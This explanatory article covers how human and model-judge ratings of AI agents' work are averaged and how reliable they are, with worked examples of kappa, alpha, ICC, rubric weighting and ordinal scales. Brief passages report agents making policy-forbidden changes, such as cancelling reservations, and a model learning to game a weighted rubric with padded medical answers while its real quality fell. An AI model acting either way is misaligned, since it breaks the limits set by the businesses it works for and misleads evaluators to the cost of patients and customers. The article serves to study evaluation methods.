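# Human ratings of AI agents' work: how scores are averaged, how reliable they are, and what they say about usefulness

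## What a rating of an agent's output contains

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works through a task over several steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet. The agent produces a deliverable, which may be a document, a spreadsheet, a code change, an answer, or a finished conversation with a customer. A rating is one judgement of one deliverable on an agreed scale. A person who gives a rating is a rater, and an AI system that gives one is a model judge. A quality score combines many ratings into a single number. Companies and researchers use these scores to compare agents and to decide whether one is ready for paid work.

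### Why people do the rating

Software can check some kinds of work. For example, it can run a project's tests on a code change, although code that passes isn't necessarily good. There is no equivalent test for a tax memo. Two sound memos can reach the same advice by different reasoning and have hardly a sentence in common, so a program that compares memos with a model answer will reject good ones. A checklist of facts can let poor memos through, because a memo can include every fact on the list and still leave the client unsure what to file and when. Slide decks are also hard to check automatically, because much of their value comes from what the author left out.

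Teams that run agents commercially have the same difficulty. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which draws on 20 case studies and a survey of deployed systems, describes coding as a rare case where compilers and tests can check the output quickly. For an AI agent that handles insurance, feedback comes late, as a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval. Of the 31 survey responses on evaluation methods, 74% reported checks by people (experts, operators or end users), 52% reported model judges and 42% reported fixed rules, with more than one answer allowed. The sample is small, and many of the human checks are approvals of single outputs that never feed into a score. Still, the order of the three methods makes sense, since the work includes customer support, personnel matters and regulatory compliance.

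The criteria are often unwritten too. Benchmarks, the standard task sets researchers use to compare AI systems, have explicit goals, whereas commercial work has constraints that outsiders cannot see and standards set by experts in the field. *AlphaEval* (2026) draws this contrast from a survey of 27 companies with AI products. Seven had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 17 had low confidence that their model updates improved the product.

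### Who rates, and how seldom anyone asks them

A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the output. The client who commissioned a report knows what it was for but may miss a technical error in it. The user who has to work from it finds the parts that are awkward or incomplete. An outside expert can spot the error but has to guess at the report's purpose. These people can rate the same report differently even if they all rate it carefully.

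Members of the public are cheaper to recruit than experts, and popular websites ask them to vote for one of two chatbot answers. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that these votes may favour long or assertive answers over accurate ones. It ranks expert judgement as the best form of human evaluation, especially for specialised work.

Published evaluations of agents seldom include a stakeholder's rating of the agent's work. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) screened 138 papers from January 2023 to April 2025 and kept 84. Of those 84, 83% used technical measures such as task success or speed, 30% used human-centred measures, and 15% used both. The share in which a stakeholder rated the agent's actual work must be lower than 30%, because the human-centred category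 also included surveys of trust, questionnaires on mental workload, and ratings that an AI system produced in imitation of a person.

### Quality, severity and noise

Suppose a reviewer gives a report 3 out of 5. It is tempting to read the 3 as a property of the report, but part of it belongs to the reviewer. A simple model separates the parts:

rating = quality of the output − severity of the rater + noise

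Severity is a rater's stable tendency to score low, so a lenient rater has negative severity. Noise is the part of a score that would change if the same person rated the same report again on another day. Suppose a report's quality is 3.6. A strict reviewer with severity 0.8 and noise of +0.2 gives it 3.0. A lenient reviewer with severity −0.5 and noise of −0.1 gives it 4.0, one point higher.

Averaging reduces noise because the ups and downs tend to cancel, but it removes differences in severity only if reviewers are assigned in a way that allows it. If the strict reviewer scores all of one agent's reports and the lenient reviewer scores all of another's, a gap of 1.3 points will remain after a hundred reports each, even if the agents are equally good. If both reviewers score both agents, the difference in severity no longer affects the comparison.

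Scores from 1 to 5 come in steps, and the steps may not be equally hard to climb. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) therefore uses a version of the model for ordered scores, the many-facet Rasch model, on ratings of summaries. For any two neighbouring scores c and c + 1:

log [ P(c + 1) / P(c) ] = quality − rater severity − criterion severity − threshold of the step

The equation includes criterion severity because high marks can be harder to earn on some criteria, such as relevance, than on others, such as grammar. When the right-hand side equals zero, the higher and lower scores are equally likely. A better output or a more lenient rater makes the higher score more likely. Estimating each rater's severity requires overlapping ratings, as the case of an interviewing agent shows later.

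"Quality" in both formulas means whatever these raters respond to on average, which could be usefulness to the client or neat formatting.

### Scales and the steps of combining

Raters answer on four kinds of scale. The simplest is a yes-or-no question, such as "Could you send this to a client?" Ordered categories such as poor, fair and good have a known order but unknown distances between them. On a numerical scale, such as an estimate of the hours needed to repair a draft, the distances are meaningful. In a pairwise comparison, the rater only picks the better of two deliverables, so general strictness doesn't matter because it applies to both. A score from 1 to 5 is usually a set of ordered categories, but evaluators treat it as a number when they average it.

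Getting from the raw ratings to a quality score then takes up to three steps.

1. Over criteria. Many evaluations use a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with weights. If a memo earns 5 for accuracy at half the weight, and 3 for clarity and 4 for completeness at a quarter each, its score is 2.5 + 0.75 + 1 = 4.25. A holistic judgement, one overall verdict, skips this step.
2. Over raters. The evaluator averages the different people's scores for the same deliverable, or takes the median or the majority verdict.
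3. Over tasks. The scores of separate deliverables become one score for the agent.

With plain averages, the order of the steps makes no difference if every rating is present, but it can if some are missing. Suppose three raters each give one memo a 5, and a single rater gives another memo a 2. The average of all four ratings is 17/4 = 4.25, while averaging within each memo first gives (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5. The first figure is higher because it counts the well-liked memo three times. Averaging over criteria also lets clear prose make up for a wrong total, which no client would accept, so some evaluators fail the whole deliverable if it fails one criterion.

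A quality score also differs from a task completion rate, which is the share of tasks that a test or a person judges done. If Agent X earns a 3 on each of ten tasks, and Agent Y earns a 5 on five tasks and a 1 on five others, both have a quality score of 3.0. But if a score of 4 or higher counts as done, Agent X has completed none of its tasks and Agent Y has completed half. Someone who can easily discard failed work would much prefer Agent Y.

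### Agreement, worked by hand

Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different raters rate the same outputs when they judge independently. Here, two raters each judged ten reports as usable or not usable.

| Report | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rater B | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

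Percent agreement is the share of reports on which the raters give the same verdict. They match on eight reports out of ten, so it is 80%. Some of that agreement could be due to chance. Rater A said yes to 80% of the reports and Rater B to 60%. If each had given verdicts at random at those rates, without reading the reports, both would have said yes 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the time and both no 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of the time, for a total agreement of 56%.

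Cohen's kappa sets the agreement beyond chance against the most that was available beyond chance. With Pₒ for observed and Pₑ for expected agreement:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.24 / 0.44 ≈ 0.55

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the raters agree as often as they would by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often than that. When nearly all verdicts are the same, kappa can be low even though raw agreement is high, as discussed later for the freelance projects. In both disagreements in this table, Rater A said yes and Rater B said no. This suggests that one rater is stricter than the other, which neither the 80% agreement nor the kappa of 0.55 shows.

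Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. It replaces Pₒ with the share of rater pairs that agree on each output, averaged over all outputs. If three raters say yes, yes and no, one pair in three agrees. Expected agreement is based on all the verdicts pooled together, regardless of who gave them. In the table, 14 of the 20 verdicts are yes, so Pₑ = 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and the coefficient is 0.22/0.42 ≈ 0.52.

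Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. The evaluator chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings, so alpha works for yes-or-no answers, ordered categories and numbers. It also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. For the ten reports, Dₒ is 0.2. Dₑ is the chance that two verdicts drawn from the 20 differ, which is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) ≈ 0.442, so alpha is 0.548.

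James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, calls alpha mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two raters and plain categories. The table is a counterexample, with alpha at 0.548 and Cohen's kappa at 0.545. They are this close partly because the sample is small. Alpha pools the raters' habits, as Fleiss' kappa does, and adds a correction for small samples. With thousands of reports in the same proportions, alpha would settle near 0.52, while Cohen's kappa would stay at 0.545.

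For numerical scores the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC: the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the outputs. In terms of the model above:

ICC = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of severity + variance of noise)

With variances of 1.0, 0.25 and 0.75, the ICC is 1.0/2.0 = 0.50. If only the ranking of the outputs matters, the evaluator can leave the severity variance of 0.25 out of the denominator, which gives 1.0/1.75 ≈ 0.57. The average of three raters' scores is more reliable than one rater's score, and its ICC is 1.0/(1.0 + 1.0/3) = 0.75. Because these versions give different values for the same ratings, readers need to know which one a report used. An ordinary correlation can't replace the ICC, because two raters correlate perfectly even if one always scores exactly one point higher than the other.

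The ICC also depends on which outputs are rated. If the same raters score a batch of very similar reports, so that the variance of quality falls from 1.0 to 0.25, the ICC drops from 0.50 to 0.20 even though the raters' severity and noise haven't changed.

### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends largely on the study's design. The following table draws on guidance from James and from Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*.

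| Measure | Suits | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | A first look at any categories | No allowance for chance |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two raters throughout, unordered categories | A near miss costs as much as a wide one |
| Weighted kappa | The same two raters, ordered categories | The result depends on the weights |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more raters, unordered categories, equally many ratings per output | No credit for near misses |
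| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, any scale, missing ratings | The result depends on the distance chosen |
| ICC | Numerical scores | Several versions with different values |

Near misses between raters matter most on scales from 1 to 5. Plain kappa treats scores of 4 and 5 as the same amount of disagreement as scores of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With the common quadratic weights, the penalty is 1 for a one-point gap and 16 for a four-point gap.

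Papers report rater agreement inconsistently. Caban examined 55 papers on agent evaluation and related methods and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement, not counting another five that gave only percent agreement. Eleven used a suitable measure and explained why they chose it. These proportions are not an estimate for the whole field, because Caban picked the papers to cover known kinds of failure and a few involved no rating at all. Several well-known benchmarks are among the 26 because a fixed program scores them and there is no second rater to compare it with.

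The coefficients can also show how closely an automatic check follows human judgement. Caban cites a preprint by Gurram in which string matching reached a kappa of only 0.049 against each of two human annotators. A single model judge reached 0.567, and the two annotators reached 0.835 with each other. This is a fair argument for keeping people involved in rating, at least for outputs of that kind.

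Even a suitable measure of agreement can mislead if the evaluator pools ratings on different criteria. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 for people rating an agent's answers, which is higher than the average over the separate criteria. Pooling can raise kappa when some criteria get more yes ratings than others. In an extreme case, two raters say yes at random 90% of the time on grammar and 10% of the time on originality. On each criterion they agree 82% of the time, exactly what chance predicts, so kappa is 0. When the two criteria are pooled, each rater says yes half the time overall, so expected agreement falls to 50%. Kappa then rises to (0.82 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.64, although the raters agree only that grammar is usually fine and originality usually isn't.

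None of these coefficients shows which rater is strict, or whether money would be better spent on more raters or more tasks. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on model judges, recommends the Rasch model for measuring strictness and generalizability theory, which splits the variance among all its sources at once, for deciding how many raters and tasks to use. It treats the two methods as complementary.

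### Why 0.7 and 0.8 are conventions

A kappa of 0.55 is "moderate" on the scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, but they set the boundaries by judgement, without evidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts acceptable agreement above 0.6 and strong agreement above 0.8. Krippendorff wanted 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. For the ICC, James reports that researchers in psychology and medicine often look for 0.75. Caban rejects the Landis and Koch scale for AI work and proposes an alpha of 0.67 for exploratory studies, 0.70 for scores concerning safety or bias, and 0.80 for scores used to decide on deployment. It is sensible to base the threshold on the consequences of a mistake, but the 0.70 and 0.80 are still proposals.

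No single cut-off for kappa could work everywhere, because kappa depends on more than the raters' skill. If two raters each pick the right category 85% of the time, with all categories equally common and errors spread evenly, their kappa is 0.49 with two categories, 0.60 with three, 0.66 with five and 0.69 with ten. The same raters would therefore fall below a cut-off of 0.6 on a yes-or-no question but above it on a five-category one.

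Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. A rough standard error for the kappa of 0.55 above is √(0.8 × 0.2/10)/0.44 ≈ 0.29, so a 95% interval runs from about 0 to 1. Ten reports are too few to distinguish a useless pair of raters from an excellent one. James's advice to publish an interval with every coefficient is more useful than any of the labels.

### Reliability and validity

A rating is reliable if another rater, or the same rater on another day, would give the same score. It is valid if it measures what people use it for, which here is the usefulness of the work. Ten reviewers might agree almost perfectly that a market report is clearly written, even if it doesn't help the client decide whether to enter the market. James points out that guidelines that are too simple can produce high agreement by themselves, and that low agreement can mean the question has more than one reasonable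 answer. For example, a client and a user who want different things from a report should disagree about it.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) shows that a judge can give consistent verdicts that often differ from the result of a benchmark's own test. In the study's 2,160 conversations, agents handled requests from simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The benchmark's test compares the company's database at the end of the conversation with the correct final state, while a model judge read the conversation and gave a pass or a fail. When run twice on the same conversation, the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the database test on only 56.2% of conversations. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that failed the test.

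Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations by hand, because a mismatch alone does not show which side is wrong. With the sample weighted to represent the full set, the judge matched their verdict on whether the task was done correctly 58.4% of the time, and the database test matched it 81.8% of the time. The judge passed all 11 conversations in which the agent had made a change that company policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation it should have refused to cancel. This judge was a small, now dated model. A stronger one came closer to the human labels but still passed six of the 11. In the terms of the rating model, the small judge had almost no noise, but its verdicts followed something other than whether the agent had done the job, perhaps how smoothly the conversation went.

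The human labels were also open to doubt. Before they discussed their differences, the two annotators agreed on 101 of the 120 conversations (84%) about whether the task was done correctly, on 89 (74%) about whether the agent had followed policy, and on 90 (75%) about whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. These are raw agreement rates on yes-or-no questions, which the annotators answered with a written guideline and the full record of the conversation.

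## Averaging five scores: the Outcome Alignment Score

The simplest quality score is a plain average. Writer, Inc., a company that sells AI agents to businesses, proposed one in November 2025 among eleven measures meant to suit any agent in any industry. AlShikh, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents*, call it the Outcome Alignment Score. It is supposed to capture how well an agent's output meets the expectations of stakeholders:

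Outcome Alignment Score = sum of evaluator scores / number of evaluations

In their example, an agent has handled five claims, which earn scores of 9, 8, 9, 7 and 8 out of 10. The result is 41/5 = 8.2. (Averaging assumes that the step from 7 to 8 is as large as the step from 8 to 9, a problem for the next section.)

The paper also compares four agent designs, with average scores from 7.76 to 8.58 over 750 tasks each. A computer program generated all these results, including the ratings that stand in for human judgement, but they can still be used to check the arithmetic.

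### How precise is 8.2?

The five scores differ from their mean by 0.8, −0.2, 0.8, −1.2 and −0.2. The squares of these differences add to 2.8. Dividing by four (one less than the number of scores) gives a variance of 0.70, and its square root is the standard deviation, 0.84. The standard error, which measures how much the average would vary from one set of five claims to another, is 0.84/√5 ≈ 0.37.

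With five scores, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side of the mean. The 2.78 comes from the t distribution, which allows for the standard deviation being estimated from only five numbers. The interval is 8.2 ± 1.04, or about 7.2 to 9.2.

The more familiar multiple of 1.96 gives a narrower interval, 7.5 to 8.9, but intervals calculated this way from five normally distributed scores contain the true average only about 88% of the time, not the nominal 95%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found the same problem in simulated tests with right-or-wrong answers, where nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. They also point out that the interval has zero width when a system gets every question right. The same thing happens here if all five claims earn a 9, whatever multiple is used,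 because the standard deviation is then zero.

All four of the paper's agents fall inside 7.2 to 9.2, so five scores couldn't distinguish the best from the worst. With 750 tasks, if scores vary from task to task as much as they do in the example, the standard error falls to 0.84/√750 ≈ 0.03, and the gap between the worst agent (7.76) and the best (8.58) is far too large to be due to chance. The two middle agents, at 8.11 and 8.18, would still be too close to distinguish.

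### What the interval covers

The standard error treats the five scores as a random draw from some larger set. What that set is depends on who scored what.

If five reviewers each score a different claim, the spread of the scores reflects differences between claims, differences in reviewers' severity, and noise. The interval then covers the agent's average on similar claims scored by similar reviewers. If one reviewer scores all five claims, that person's severity shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the spread. If five people score a single claim, the interval covers only the average score that similar people would give that claim, and the agent's next claim could be much worse.

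The variances from the earlier ICC example (1.0 for quality, 0.25 for severity and 0.75 for noise) show how much this matters:

| Who scored what | Standard error that the spread suggests | True standard error for the agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Five claims, a different reviewer for each | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Five claims, one reviewer for all | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| One claim, five reviewers | 0.45 | 1.10 |

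The third design looks the most precise and is actually the least.

Sometimes the evaluator cares only about these five claims, perhaps because they are the whole job. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, separates performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. For the fixed set, real differences between the claims don't add uncertainty, so the ordinary interval is too wide. But with only one score per claim, the evaluator can't distinguish those differences from the reviewers' noise, and so can't remove them from the interval.

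Large evaluations can have this gap too. In *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026), four annotators labelled 12,980 records, but each record went to only one of them, so we can't calculate how much they agree. This is true even though an average over that many records has a tiny standard error.

When the same reviewers score many outputs, the scores are also less independent than they look. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled safety ratings that 123 people had given to 350 chatbot conversations, and tested whether 5,000 ratings were enough to distinguish a good model from a slightly worse one. The p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045 when they accounted for who had rated what. The case of the three clinicians covers how many raters are enough.

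Asking one model judge to score the same output five times helps even less. If ρ is the correlation between repeated ratings, N of them are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ratings. With ρ at 0.5, five ratings are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and more repeats can never raise that above 2. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings were equivalent to between one and two independent ones.

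### Three experts, four criteria and an alpha of 0.70

The paper's appendix sets out a fuller protocol. Three experts in the field score each output from 1 to 10 on four criteria, and the weights are:

score = 0.4 × correctness + 0.3 × completeness + 0.2 × relevance + 0.1 × presentation

The protocol also requires a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.70 in each domain. AlShikh and colleagues report no alpha, and one calculated from invented ratings couldn't have been meaningful.

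An alpha of 0.70 is a strict requirement when scores vary little. For numerical scores, alpha is close to the version of the ICC that counts differences in severity as disagreement, so an alpha of 0.70 means that about 70% of the variance in scores comes from differences between the outputs. If the scores are as tightly bunched as those of the five claims, with a total variance of 0.70, severity and noise together can contribute at most 0.21. To meet the requirement, two experts scoring the same claim on a ten-point scale could differ by only about half a point on average.

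Real raters can be much further apart. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four people scored teams' proposals. The strictest rater averaged 3.05 and the most lenient 5.36. Their scores correlated at 0.35 to 0.55, so they broadly agreed on which teams did well, but alpha was close to zero because it counts differences in strictness as disagreement. To get near 0.70, an evaluation team in this position would have to train its raters to use the scale the same way or adjust the scores for strictness.

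### How a wrong answer scores 7.2

Suppose the experts do agree, and they give a report 3 for correctness and 10 for each of the other three criteria. Its score is 1.2 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7.2. A report with 7 on all four criteria scores lower, at 7.0, even though the client would be better off with it.

Any weighted average allows this kind of compensation. Under this rubric's weights, an agent can make up for one lost point of correctness with two points of relevance or four of presentation. An agent with the lowest possible mark for correctness, a 1, still scores 6.4 if its other marks are perfect.

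Experts might rarely give such lopsided marks, since a reviewer who finds a serious error will probably also mark the report down for completeness and relevance. But the loophole becomes serious when someone optimises for the score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small language model on medical questions and rewarded it with a weighted sum of rubric criteria. The model's score on detailed rubrics of that kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate physician-written criteria, which test whether the answer gets the key decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model had learned to write answers four times as long, full of easy points. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria. A model judge did the scoring, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but two judges who saw no rubric also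 preferred the untrained model's medical answers.

The evidence is mixed on whether changing the weights helps. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), by Yang, Pan and colleagues, a wrong answer about the capital of France beats the right one when all criteria count equally, because it has a heading and a friendly closing. The researchers had a language model compare the criteria in pairs to decide which mattered more, and the resulting weights matched human preferences better than equal weights did. However, *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found no consistent gain from reweighting, and in the medical experiment a reweighted rubric did no better than the original (25.3 against 26.0).

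Better weights may well help when the starting point is as crude as in the Paris example, but they can't stop high scores on some criteria from making up for low scores on others. If correctness counted for 45% in Writer's rubric, the faulty report would drop to 6.85, just behind the report with 7s throughout. To push it below 5, correctness would need more than 71% of the weight, and the other three criteria would hardly matter.

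There also isn't always a right set of weights. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe two answers to a travel question, one giving more options and costs and the other giving a single short recommendation. The first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights and loses by the same margin under another, and the rubric permits both sets. They argue that whoever declares a winner in such a case should state the trade-off that decided it.

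### Minimums, lowest scores and medians

Evaluators can also change how they combine the criteria. The table shows the results of applying five rules to three reports. Each report's marks are listed in the order correctness, completeness, relevance, presentation.

| Rule | Wrong but polished (3, 10, 10, 10) | Solid (7, 7, 7, 7) | Good but untidy (9, 9, 9, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 7.2 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
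| Weighted average, with a minimum of 6 for correctness | fails | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Lowest criterion | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Median of the criteria | 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 6.2 | 7.0 | 8.3 |

A minimum score for correctness catches the wrong report without affecting the others, but a small scoring error can put a report near the minimum below it. With the noise variance of 0.75 used above, a report whose true correctness is 6.5 would fall below the minimum about 28% of the time if one expert scored it, and about 16% of the time if three did. Setting a pass mark on every criterion and counting the passes is worse, because it ignores differences between scores on the same side of the pass mark. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes that this produces many ties. With four criteria, there are only five possible totals.

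Reporting the lowest criterion makes every weakness visible, but it penalises untidy formatting almost as heavily as wrong facts. It is also biased downwards. If a report deserves a 7 on all four criteria, noise will usually push at least one score lower, and the expected minimum is about 6.1. The rule makes more sense where any failure is disqualifying. *AdaRubric* (2026) recommends it for safety-critical tasks, taking the lowest score over the steps of an agent's work, and offers the geometric mean for cases where balance matters. The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so a low score pulls the result down more than it would in an ordinary average. It puts the three reports in a sensible order here, but it depends on the ratios between scores, and it isn't obvious that a 6 is "twice" a 3.

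The median is a bad way to combine criteria, since it gives the incorrect report a perfect 10. It works better for combining raters. If four people give a report 8 and one gives it 2, the mean is 6.8 and the median is 8, so the median protects the score from a careless rater. But if the person who gave the 2 was the only one to notice an error, the median hides that error. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), a tool for testing agents, handles this reasonably well for a panel of model judges by taking the median on each criterion and recording a dissent when any judge scores well below it.

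When a study has very few human raters, the whole distribution is worth publishing next to the median. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), six practitioners rated reports from a single agent and from a team of agents. The single agent's median usefulness rating was 1.5 points higher than the team's in one scenario and 2 points lower in the other, so a score pooled across the two scenarios would have hidden most of the difference.

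### Managers who give 9 and users who give 4

Unlike the raters discussed so far, stakeholders often judge the same work by different criteria. Suppose five managers give a report 9 because it is short and ready for the board, and five users give it 4 because they can't trace its figures. The mean is 6.5, which matches neither group's view, and the 95% interval of about 4.6 to 8.4 excludes both scores.

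The mean also depends on whom the evaluator invites. Eight managers and two users would give the report a mean of 8.0, but if the group had two managers and eight users with the same opinions, the mean would be 5.0.

There is still a reasonable case for averaging. Some disagreement comes from error rather than a difference in perspective, as when a manager gives a 9 without checking whether the totals add up. *STABLEVAL* (2026), a method for ranking agents from human judgements, models the differences between annotators but still assumes that each output has one underlying level of correctness. A company that can buy only one agent also has to weigh the managers' ratings against the users', and if it doesn't calculate an overall score, it will do so informally.

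The opposing view is that the disagreement is part of the result. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated AI answers on mental health. One expert gave 170 answers a 4 for their handling of boundaries, and another gave 163 of those same answers a 2. Averaging the two scores gives 3, which neither expert gave. A pattern this regular can't be noise, but from the scores alone, the second expert could just be a harsher grader, and an evaluator could subtract that difference. The study's argument that their standards really differed also relies on the experts' explanations, in which the stricter one put more emphasis on cultural context and engagement with the patient.

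Pan and colleagues measured how well other people's ratings can stand in for a person's own. They used 2,707 comparisons in which a person had judged two AI answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and picked an overall winner. Under their rule, an answer wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The result contradicted the person's overall choice 0.6% of the time when the rule was applied to that person's own judgements, and 28.8% of the time when it was applied to the average judgements of three other raters. Using one other rater instead of three made little difference, so the cause is disagreement between people, not the averaging. Some of that disagreement could still be error, because someone who misreads an answer will carry the mistake into both the criteria and the overall choice.

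To tell which kind of disagreement is present, an evaluator needs several people from each group to rate the same outputs, because one manager and one user are not enough. If the raters within each group agree, as in the example, the gap reflects a difference between the groups. If scores also vary widely within each group, much of the gap is probably due to noise and to some individuals rating more harshly than others.

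*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three ways to report results across groups: pool everyone, give each group equal weight, or report the group with the worst result. It presents none of them as right in every case. For a report that 5 managers and 100 users will read, pooling all the readers gives 4.2, equal weights give 6.5, and the worst group gives 4. These figures measure different things, so the evaluator should state what the reported figure measures. Whichever method is used, the evaluator should also report both group scores, with each group's size and an interval, since a group of five has margins as wide as those for the five claims.

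All of this requires keeping the individual scores. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), a panel of technologists, architects, developers, subject experts and business stakeholders scored agent platforms from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions. The evaluators took plain averages and did not keep each rater's scores, so no one can now check whether the business stakeholders and the technologists preferred the same platform.

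Asking a model judge for a single score for all stakeholders doesn't avoid the problem either. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) found that these scores became less stable as the number of stakeholders grew, at least for responses of medium or high quality. With eight stakeholders, changing how the text presented them moved the score 2.6 times as much as the judge's own randomness did.

### Quality scores and completed tasks

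A high Outcome Alignment Score is more convincing if agents that earn one also finish more of their tasks. AlShikh and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between the score and the task completion rate, which they call the goal completion rate. They take the strong correlations among their measures as a sign that the framework is internally consistent.

The paper's table by domain shows a weaker link between completion and quality. The chain-of-thought agent, which works through problems in long written reasoning, completed only 70% of its finance tasks, the lowest rate of any agent in any domain. Yet its quality score in finance was 8.23, the highest of its five domains. Across all 20 combinations of agent and domain, the correlation between completion and quality is about 0.52, but nearly all of that comes from differences between the agents' overall averages. Within each agent, the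 two are almost unrelated across domains, with a correlation of about 0.04.

This result comes from simulated ratings, so it doesn't show that experts admired work that failed. The researchers assigned each type of agent a typical level on each measure, adjusted it for the difficulty of the domain and added random variation. An agent with high settings for both completion and quality will produce a correlation between them, whatever real experts would think of its work. The 0.82 and the finance result both follow from these settings, and neither is evidence about real agents. The paper lists the simulated ratings among its limitations and calls for validation with actual agents and human evaluators.

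## The same work rated on different scales

Suppose three raters score two reports out of 5. They give the first report 3, 3 and 3, and the second 1, 3 and 4. The first has the higher average, 3.0 against 2.67. But a 3 might mean "needs a day's work" and a 4 "ready to send", while the lower scores are different degrees of bad. If the step from 3 to 4 is worth three ordinary steps, a 4 should count as 6, and the second report then has the higher average, (1 + 3 + 6)/3 = 3.33 against 3.0.

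Ordered categories like these form an ordinal scale, while degrees Celsius form an interval scale because their steps are equal. On an ordinal scale, any numbering that keeps the order is equally valid, so a comparison of averages is safe only if every such numbering puts the same set of ratings ahead. That happens when one set has at least as large a share of its ratings at or above every category as the other set does, a condition called stochastic dominance. For example, scores of 3, 3 and 4 dominate scores of 3, 3 and 3, but neither 3, 3 and 3 nor 1, 3 and 4 dominates the other.

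In *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) recommend checking for dominance before comparing averages. In one invented example, 100 Marines and 100 students report how often they feel sad, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The students average 3.62 and the Marines 2.75, yet 30 Marines and 20 students answer "always". Rank tests, the usual substitute for averages on ordinal data, don't solve this problem because they also reduce each group to a single position.

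### What goes wrong when categories become numbers

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed three psychology journals and found that every article analysing ordinal data from rating scales had treated the categories as numbers. They showed that this can cause false alarms (finding a difference that doesn't exist), misses (overlooking a real one) and reversals (getting the direction of a difference wrong). Averaging several ordinal questions doesn't prevent these errors, so they can also affect rubrics that average scores across criteria.

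They recommend the ordered-probit model instead. It works in four steps.

1. Each rater forms an impression of an output on a continuous scale that nobody observes. The impressions of one agent's outputs follow a normal distribution with average μ and spread σ.
2. Thresholds τ cut this scale into categories. Five categories need four thresholds, and the model doesn't assume that they are equally spaced.
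3. The rater reports the category that contains the impression. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, then

P(score = k) = Φ((τₖ − μ)/σ) − Φ((τₖ₋₁ − μ)/σ)

4. Software finds the thresholds, averages and spreads that make the observed ratings most probable. The evaluator then compares the agents' values of μ.

For example, suppose raters call 5 of one agent's 100 reports poor, 45 fair, 30 good and 20 excellent. If we set this agent's average quality to 0 and its spread to 1, the thresholds between ratings are −1.64, 0 and 0.84, which cut off the lowest 5%, 50% and 80% of a normal distribution. "Fair" therefore covers about twice as wide a range of quality as "good". If raters call 2 of a second agent's reports poor, 29 fair, 32 good and 37 excellent, an average of 0.5 fits those ratings closely.

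All three of Liddell and Kruschke's errors can occur even when the steps are equal. In the table below, the thresholds are at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and one agent is steady and the other is erratic.

| Agent | True average | Spread | Average rating (1 to 5) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4.6 | 0.5 | 4.57 | |
| Erratic, equally good | 4.6 | 2.0 | 4.02 | False alarm |
| Erratic, better | 5.0 | 2.0 | 4.23 | Reversal |
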